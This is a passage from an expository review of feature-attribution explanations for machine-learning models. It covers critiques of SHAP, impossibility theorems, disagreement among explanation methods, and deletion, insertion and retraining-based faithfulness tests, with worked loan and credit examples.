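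Relevance also misses some of the ways a feature can matter. In the four-feature tree, feature 1 is irrelevant because it appears in no minimal sufficient set, and Huang and Marques-Silva call such a feature "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". But changing feature 2 turns the output from 0 to 1 only because feature 1 is 0. If both features changed, the output would stay at 0, which someone planning to change feature 2 needs to know.

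Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that no sound theory can survive a single counterexample, but whether their examples refute a theory depends on what it claims. Shapley's axioms guarantee a score of zero only to a feature that never changes v(S), whichever other features are known, and feature 1 changes it in both examples. The examples do refute a looser claim that Štrumbelj and Kononenko made in 2010 when they proposed Shapley values for explaining predictions. They wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0, but they did not define influence, and the claim is false in the ordinary sense of the word.

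Another reply is that a different version of the Shapley value, such as one that uses a single baseline, might do better. Huang and Marques-Silva report that baselines caused even more problems in their first experiments. The scores also depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. In the table of baselines above, feature 2 correctly gets all the credit against (0, 1), but feature 1 gets twice as much as feature 2 against (1, 1).

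The defence succeeds for someone who wants to know which features push a model's outputs up or down across many cases. It does not help a refused applicant who wants to know what the refusal depended on, yet ranking features by "importance" for one decision encourages people to read the scores that way. Neither a high SHAP score nor a score of zero shows whether changing the feature would change the prediction.

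Marques-Silva and colleagues also point out a problem that does not depend on what relevance means, which is that an average output makes no sense when the classes are unordered categories. If a developer numbers three diseases 1, 2 and 3, renumbering them changes the scores. Developers can avoid this by explaining the model's probability for one class instead of the class number.

### Changing the value function

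In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) attribute the problem to the value function, not the Shapley formula. They keep the formula but replace the average output, as the value function, with something closer to relevance. Létoffé and colleagues studied two main options in 2024. One sets v(S) to the probability that the output stays the same when the features in S are fixed. The other sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For numerical outputs, the user decides how much the output can change and still count as "the same".

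| Value function | Two-feature example | Four-feature tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average output (SHAP) | ½, 0 | 0.172, then −0.120 three times |
| Probability of the same output | 0, ½ | −0.172, then 0.120 three times |
| Sufficient or not | 0, 1 | 0, then ⅓ three times |

The probability version is easy to adopt because it only requires running the existing SHAP software on a model whose output shows whether the original output has stayed the same. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees from earlier work. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs with ordinary SHAP and for none with the new version. But they had chosen trees on which SHAP was known to fail and whose outputs took more than two values. When a model has only two outputs, the new version can only keep the scores or reverse their signs, so feature 1 still ranks first in the four-feature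 tree.

The sufficiency version solves the problem by construction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that it gives a feature a score of zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. However, its scores are less informative. For the refused loan applicant with income 5 and debt 2, neither number alone guarantees refusal, since someone with the same income and no debt would be approved, as would someone with the same debt and a higher income. Both features therefore get a score of ½. SHAP's +2 and −3 at least show that the income was above average and that the debt, not the income, lowered the applicant's score.

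The sufficiency version is also harder to compute. When features are independent, exact SHAP scores take polynomial time for a class of logic circuits that includes binary decision trees, meaning the number of steps grows only as a power of the circuit's size. The same is true of the probability version. The sufficiency version is NP-hard for this class, so no efficient algorithm for the whole class is known or expected. All three are feasible to compute from a complete table of the model's inputs and outputs, but that table doubles in length with every yes-or-no feature.

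### Explanations with a guarantee

A minimal sufficient set can also serve as an explanation without any scores. It gives a rule that holds for every possible input, such as "if features 2, 3 and 4 are 0, the output is 0". One way to find such a set is to start with all the features fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, an automated reasoning program searches for an input that matches the features still fixed but has a different output. If there is none, the released feature stays free. Otherwise it is fixed again. In the four-feature tree, this procedure releases feature 1 and keeps the other three.

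Counterfactual explanations also have a counterpart in logic, a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. The same tree has three such sets, {2}, {3} and {4}. A feature is relevant if and only if it appears in one of these sets, so listing them also shows which features are relevant.

Finding one minimal sufficient set takes one search per feature, but each search can be very slow for a complex model. Calculating Shapley scores from sufficiency takes far more searches, and Marques-Silva and colleagues accept that this is unlikely to scale to large models. Their program, nuSHAP, therefore checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs by looking for a row that matches the fixed features but has a different output. This check takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. nuSHAP then estimates the scores from randomly chosen feature orders, with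 a known bound on the probable error from this step.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, giving both programs the same samples. The two programs' rankings of the top five features had essentially nothing in common. This only confirms that the programs measure different things. The researchers treat it as conclusive evidence against SHAP, but it counts as an error by SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard.

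The guarantee now covers only the sample, and in a sparse sample it can hold trivially. If no two people in a dataset have exactly the same income, no row can contradict the claim that this applicant's income is sufficient for the refusal. If the same is true of every other feature, each counts as sufficient by itself and all get the same score. Marques-Silva and colleagues let users treat nearby values as equal, which makes matches more likely, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

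## Proofs that scores for one prediction can leave a model unknown

Huang and Marques-Silva found particular functions on which SHAP misleads, which leaves open whether another method would do better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit that applies to many methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). They showed that using feature scores to predict what will happen if a feature changes may work no better than guessing when the scores come from SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other method that is both "complete" and "linear".

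### Same score, opposite behaviour

A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

If a model has one feature and the baseline is 0, completeness alone determines the feature's score, which is the model's output minus its output at 0. Suppose that f(0) = 0, f(2) = 8 and the slope at 2 is −1. The score at 2 is +8, yet raising the feature slightly above 2 lowers the output. Model A in the table is an example.

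| Model | Output up to 1 | Output beyond 1 | Score at 2 | Raising the feature from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9x | 10 − x | +8 | lowers the output |
| B | 7x | 6 + x | +8 | raises the output |
| C | 10 − x | 10 − x | −2 | lowers the output |

Models A and B have the same output at 2 and the same score, but their outputs move in opposite directions when the input changes. Models A and C are identical for every input above 1, but one has a score of +8 and the other −2 because they differ at the baseline.

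The example extends by linearity to models with many features. If a model uses only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference and the others each get a score of zero, as in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

### Why the best guarantee equals guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues measure how much the scores help by treating the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises when the feature rises, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and may use any rule, including a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. They calculate each for the model on which the rule does worst.

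The theorem is that specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. Someone who ignores the scores can reach 1 by flipping a coin (½ + ½) or always rejecting (0 + 1).

This follows from models A and B, which have the same scores, so any rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both. The rule is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, and including other models cannot raise the worst-case probabilities of being right.

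The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. A single training example outside the range is enough to meet the baseline condition. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions like A and B, which have the desired behaviour inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLUs are rich enough at moderate size, but linear models are not, and most methods recover the behaviour of linear models correctly.

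The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. In the example, the gradient is −1 for A and +1 for B, which correctly describes the effect of any small enough change. For larger changes, the gradient can also fail, because the function may curve.

Because a worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead, Bilodeau and colleagues also study simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They give conditions under which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. One example is ax² − x at x = 1, with a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average ¾. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is a/4 − 1, so their signs differ when a is between ½ and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. The score is positive only if a exceeds 4, which almost never happens, so its sign hardly depends on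 the model.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables, including credit approvals and the age of abalone, and three of them small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. This gave them correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The sensitivity question is the one to answer when checking whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

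Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guesses in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones. The features were single pixels, and few people look at a heatmap to find out what brightening one pixel would do. A map that fails this test could still mark the right region. With tabular data, people do try to answer the tested questions with scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival in the trial.

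### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know how a higher income would change a model's output can run the model with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues use this idea to test whether a feature has any effect within a range. The test tries random values from the range and reports an effect if any of them changes the output. It never gives a false alarm, and it misses a real effect only if it tries none of the values that change the output.

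To guarantee that the test will probably find an effect, the user has to know a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most L per unit, the range has width δ and the effect has size ε, then n queries find it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries have a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per query falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed. By the same calculation, 20 features would require about 200 million queries.

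Direct querying is therefore practical for questions about a few features. It also requires access to the model, which a lender has but a refused applicant usually does not. Knowing L would not help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models that satisfy such a limit.

### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues test whether we can use scores to answer a particular question. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation rules out any way the model might treat other inputs.

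The definition starts from what the recipient already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. Learning the model's output for one input rules out all trees that give a different output for that input. The explanation then rules out any remaining trees that would have received a different explanation. Almost every explanation rules out something. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at a split, so learning that it is zero rules out only trees that split at this applicant's exact income or debt.

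Günther and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard. They take a random sample of other inputs and consider every combination of outputs the model could give for them. An explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, it rules out at least one of these combinations. It is uninformative if all of them almost certainly remain possible, however large the sample.

This definition comes from a revised version of the paper. The 2025 version defined an explanation as informative if it reduced Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1. Every explanation that meets the old definition also meets the new one, but some meet only the new one. A proof that a method is uninformative is therefore stronger under the new definition.

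The table gives the main results. An anchor is a box of feature values around the input, such as "income below £40,000 and debt above £15,000". Its precision is the share of cases in the box that get the same decision as the input.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even if their slope is limited; polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
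| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual not guaranteed to be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees with a known maximum depth; functions that change at a limited rate, if the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |

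The result for sums of trees is surprising because SHAP measures exactly what it is meant to measure on these models. If a lender adds points for income to points for debt, SHAP recovers exactly how many points an applicant's income earned compared with the average. But a tree of unlimited depth could give any number of points to an income £1 higher, so the applicant can't rely on the SHAP score to predict the effect of a pay rise. Limiting the depth changes this, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs and cannot fit every combination of outputs on a large sample.

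Anchors with a precision of exactly 100% and counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest are informative for trees of any depth, because both establish the model's decision for a whole region. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every closer input gets the original decision. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof requires boxes that do not overlap. But the framework rules out a function only if it is certain to be wrong. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some functions improbable, which would often be enough for a practical decision.

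### What a limit on curvature adds

Suppose that at one input a model's output is 0.6 and its slope is 0.1. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, the output one unit away could be almost anything. Even if the slope always stays between −1 and 1, the output there could be anywhere between −0.4 and 1.6, and knowing that the slope starts at 0.1 does not narrow this range.

A limit on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, makes the gradient useful. If the curvature is at most β in either direction, then

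f(x) + slope × h − ½βh² ≤ f(x + h) ≤ f(x) + slope × h + ½βh².

With β = 0.2 and h = 1, the output must be between 0.6 and 0.8. Two units away, it can be between 0.4 and 1.2. If approval requires 0.65, the applicant can't tell from either range whether the change would be enough, so an explanation can be informative in the formal sense and still not answer the applicant's question. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

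### Scores that guide a change

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) set a weaker requirement than predicting the output. The scores must point in a direction that would achieve what a person wants within the distance that person can move, which they call recourse sensitivity. They also want the explanation to be robust, meaning that it changes continuously as the input changes. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

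The proof idea uses f(x) = x². Suppose someone can change x by up to 2 and wants to increase f(x) by at least 1. If x is below −0.75, only decreasing it works. If x is above 0.75, only increasing it works, and in between, either works. A score whose sign shows which way to move must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the score changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

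A more practical example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The simplified model accepts a picture if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. If the two are equally bright, making the background lighter or darker would help, but the gradient is zero. For one rejected picture of this kind, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced flat maps that didn't show how to get it accepted.

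Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it is possible, but they can change abruptly between similar people. Near the centre of a circle of rejected inputs, one person might be told to go north and an almost identical person to go south. Fokkema and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the accepted inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The linear loan formula meets this condition, so its nearest counterfactuals are robust and useful.

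For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people several options instead of one, because a set of options need not change abruptly when the single best option does. They think a developer who has to choose should put helping the person before robustness. The conflict they prove arises around inputs where the best direction switches, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem can apply at any input.

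### The length of an exact explanation

All of these results concern explanations that summarize a model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations from which a computer could recover the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. They prove that if a model performs well on a complex task, no such explanation can be both short enough to understand and completely faithful.

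The argument is about data compression. If someone has such an explanation for an input x, the correct answer y can be encoded in a few extra bits whenever the model considers it likely. The explanation and these bits together form a program that produces y from x. No such program can be shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest one. Leaving out small terms, this gives

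explanation length + (−log Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x),

where Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer and C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, with everything measured in bits. If the answer is complex and the model predicts it well, the explanation must be long.

A model's weights are one completely faithful explanation of it, but there are far too many to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading without a break takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each contains 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read.

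The inequality is less restrictive than this example might suggest. A program can always print the answer, so C(y|x) is at most slightly more than the length of the answer. For a yes-or-no loan decision, the theorem requires almost nothing, and even for a page of text it never requires an explanation much longer than a page. It also doesn't limit explanations that are only approximately faithful, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They sensibly recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, but the fact that the weights are unreadable supports this more than the theorem does.

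### Whether trained models resemble the counterexamples

One objection to these worst-case proofs is that trained models are not arbitrary functions. A network fitted to past loans may never give very different scores to incomes £1 apart. If so, its explanations could be a good guide even though the theorems allow exceptions.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, provide some support for this. They tested whether explanations are good enough to rebuild a model's predictions on new data, using 13 real datasets and four types of model. For SHAP, they plotted each feature's scores against its values, averaged the scores in up to 20 bins to get a curve, and added up the curves. They fitted only the overall level to the model's predictions. As a control, they averaged the model's outputs instead of the scores in the same way, and this did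 worse than every explanation method they tried.

These results suggest that explanations of real models often carry over to other inputs. But the control is only one simple way to use the outputs, so beating it does not prove that the scores contain information the outputs lack. The test also combines many explanations to predict general behaviour, whereas a refused applicant has one explanation and wants to know the effect of one change.

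Other evidence supports the critics. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data in the ordinary way, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients still did little better than guessing about small changes. Günther and colleagues describe a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) whose decision at a counterfactual changes a tiny distance away. They also note that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are often noisy, while those of networks trained to resist small disturbances are often easier to interpret.

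The objection also depends on knowledge from outside the explanation. If a lender knows that its model changes slowly, the scores may well be useful, but the lender has to establish this and tell the recipient. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations without such a guarantee can help with debugging or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They are concerned about high-risk decisions, including those covered by the EU AI Act.

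### Ways to restore information

One remedy is for the developer to disclose a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation. This is easy for a decision tree, because anyone with the model can count its depth. It is harder for a ReLU network, because its slope changes abruptly wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so its curvature has no finite limit.

Another remedy is an explanation that is valid for a region. Günther and colleagues propose reporting a gradient together with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this combination is informative even for functions where the gradient alone is not. A ReLU network is exactly linear in any region where no ReLU switches, so a developer could report the gradient and the size of that region, although the region may be very small. Either way, the recipient has to trust the developer's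 figures. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, showing that auditing explanations afterwards is hard.

Rudin's proposal to use an interpretable model avoids this problem. Anyone who can see a tree with three splits can work out its decision for every applicant and check any advice against it. Rudin expects such models to exist for many tasks because, when the data allow many different models to predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The theorems strengthen the case for interpretable models, since the restrictions that make explanations informative are mostly limits on complexity.

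The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate, and recent results on tables suggest that the loss is often small but not always zero. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable. It matched XGBoost, a leading method that combines many trees, on two of six datasets and fell slightly short on the other four. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all six, so choosing the simplest type of model can mean losing more accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes a model that has 14 to 28 times fewer fitted components than XGBoost and two similar methods, and that closed much, but not all, of the accuracy gap.

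## Tests of explanations that contradict each other

Anyone who keeps a complex model has to choose a method to explain it, and different methods often give different answers about the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

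### How much the methods disagree

The interviewees compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. They rarely compared the scores themselves, because LIME and SHAP scores measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these feature comparisons into six measures. The table applies them to the refused loan applicant. The gradient is 2 for income and −3 for debt, and the Integrated Gradients scores, with a baseline of zero, are +10 and −6. The table ranks features by absolute score and uses the top two.

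| Measure | What it gives | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both explanations list | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | −1 |
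| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 |

A low value shows that a user who wants "the most important feature" in the loan decision will get debt from one method and income from the other. It does not prove that either method has failed, because both explanations are correct.

Krishna and colleagues found the same split in a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Disagreement was worse for a news article classifier, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended heavily on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which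 score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they thought a pair disagreed, they could choose one explanation or neither. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults in a model, because an explanation that correctly exposes a fault is likely to look wrong.

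Fourteen participants had encountered contradictory explanations in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two measured faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or do not know what to do is therefore based on 12 of these 14 participants.

One proposed fix is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers set the amount of disagreement during training. This may confuse users less, but it changes the model without showing which method was right about the original one. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that judging one method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly ideal.

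### Deletion and insertion

A more direct test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the output changes. The versions researchers most often use on images come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test removes features one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and runs the model after each removal. If the explanation has found what the model relies on, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve of outputs is good. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

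Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't require a person to outline the object, because a network may use something outside that outline, such as the road beneath a car.

The two tests can give opposite verdicts. Take the model

f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.4, and let deletion mean setting a feature to zero. Since x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, the table covers all six possible rankings. The mean output stands in for the area under the curve.

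| Ranking | Outputs under deletion | Mean | Outputs under insertion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.80 | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.85 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.95 | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.95 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.85 | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.80 |

The rankings x₁, x₃, x₂ and x₂, x₃, x₁ tie for worst under deletion and for best under insertion. This happens because x₁ and x₂ are redundant, since either one alone keeps the maximum at 1. Deleting x₁ has no effect until x₂ is also deleted, so a ranking scores better under deletion if it lists both early. Under insertion, x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is present, so a ranking scores better if x₃ comes next. SHAP with a baseline of zero gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0.5 each and x₃ a score of 0.4, which produces the best ranking for deletion but only the middle one for insertion.

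Some researchers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this to evaluate a method that optimizes these areas directly. In the example, the difference favours x₁, x₂, x₃. But the single number doesn't show that the tests disagree, and x₁, x₃, x₂ is still the better order for someone who needs the shortest list of features that would produce nearly the full output.

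Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. Two of the tests they study apply to explanations that only name a set of features. Sufficiency is how much the model's output drops when it gets only those features, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops when those features are missing, and should be high. In the example, naming only x₁ gives a sufficiency of 0.4 and a comprehensiveness of 0, while naming only x₃ gives a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. So x₁ is the better explanation on sufficiency and x₃ is better on comprehensiveness, and more data would not change this.

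On one view, an explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, but a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that these features were enough to produce the output or that the output depended on them. A user has to decide which meaning is intended before choosing a test.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, compared with an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score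 by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with x₁ and x₂ above, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask lenders to justify the Shapley ranking by the notice's purpose, rather than offering a replacement rule.

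### Deleted inputs that resemble nothing in the training data

Setting x₁ to zero is harmless in a formula, but a photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything an image classifier has seen in training. The classifier's output may change because it has lost evidence or because the picture is strange. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network might mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because networks can often fill in small blurred patches from the surroundings.

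This choice of baseline affects which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with baselines such as noise, a single value or shuffled pixels. They found that the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, and they prove that this can happen even with a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, which favors gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, which favors plain gradients.

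Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because the test mostly rewarded maps that quickly made the picture look normal again. About 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network normally processes, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason, and adds that insertion favours spread-out maps while deletion favours sharp ones.

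A good filler would remove information and still leave a normal-looking input, but none of the common fillers that Picard and colleagues tested did both. With most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image made entirely of filler. Picard and colleagues instead generate a filler image for each network that brings the activations just before its output layer close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but it means that different networks are tested with different fillers.

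Some tests of this kind also give high scores to incorrect maps. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites work by Poppi and colleagues, who built an intentionally incorrect map called Fake-CAM and found that it could score higher than leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness.

### Removal with retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of strange inputs by training a new network on them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

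1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this accuracy with the result of removing the same number of pixels at random. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

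The random comparison shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it in that form.

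On all three image datasets tested, removing the pixels chosen by gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did less damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than chance.

Retraining has drawbacks beyond the computing time. It produces a different network from the one being explained, and the new network can learn to use whatever information remains after the features marked by the map are removed. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, a model retrained without x₁ uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, even if the original model used only x₁. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest removing features in several steps, which should reveal a sudden fall in accuracy once the last redundant copy is gone.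 *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, such as a blank area in the shape of a deleted bird, which the original network never had as a cue.

A map can also get a good ROAR score without using any information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give the example of a label that always equals the first of two coin flips. A map that points to the first flip for every model gets the best possible score, even for a model that uses only the second.

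They found a similar effect with photographs of birds. Accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice depended on the model. Blurring a saliency map makes the removed areas more compact, so it should also help, and it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. Yet blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. This bias toward compact areas may explain part of the success of the squared and variance-based methods, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

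### Stability tests

A stability test adds a little noise to an input, recomputes the explanation, measures how much it changes, and averages the change over many repetitions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses one such measure, Average Sensitivity, alongside insertion and deletion.

The three-feature model shows why the result needs careful interpretation. At (1.01, 1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0, 0.4), because x₁ is the larger of the first two inputs. At (1, 1.01, 1), it is (0, 1, 0.4). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also moves all the credit for the maximum from x₁ to x₂. SHAP scores hardly change, with x₁ and x₂ getting 0.51 and 0.50 at the first point and the reverse at the second. SHAP would therefore score better on a stability test, although the gradient correctly identifies which inputs affect the output when changed slightly at each point. A method that always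 returned the same map would score best on this test but fail a randomization test.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data in which they know what matters. Even then, they may disagree about the right answer. Suppose that

x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise,

where the signal and the noise are independent, and that the model has to predict the signal. The formula x₁ − x₂ does this perfectly. By itself, x₂ reveals nothing about the signal. But if the signal and the noise vary equally, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone leaves half of the signal's variance unexplained, and adding x₂ removes all of that error. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor.

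The gradient is (1, −1), so x₂ looks as important as x₁. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, count this as an error because they follow earlier work that requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the target. On that view, the explanation could lead a scientist to mistake x₂ for a sign of disease, or a developer to make the model worse by removing x₂ as a misleading shortcut. The other view is that the explanation should describe the model, which does use x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. A broken sensor that reported x₂ as zero would change the output to 4. The usual meaning of faithfulness supports this second view, but an explanation that scores well on faithfulness could still lead the scientist to mistake x₂ for a sign of disease.

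Suppressors also change how we should interpret a small experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to support ROAR. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Deletion without retraining made this ranking look good, because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until all 12 were removed, which Hooker and colleagues considered the correct result. But their formula adds a shared disturbance, much stronger than the signal, to all 16 features. The 12 features are therefore suppressors, and a least-squares model uses them to cancel the disturbance. The original model did depend on them, as deletion indicated, even though a new model could do without them, as ROAR showed.

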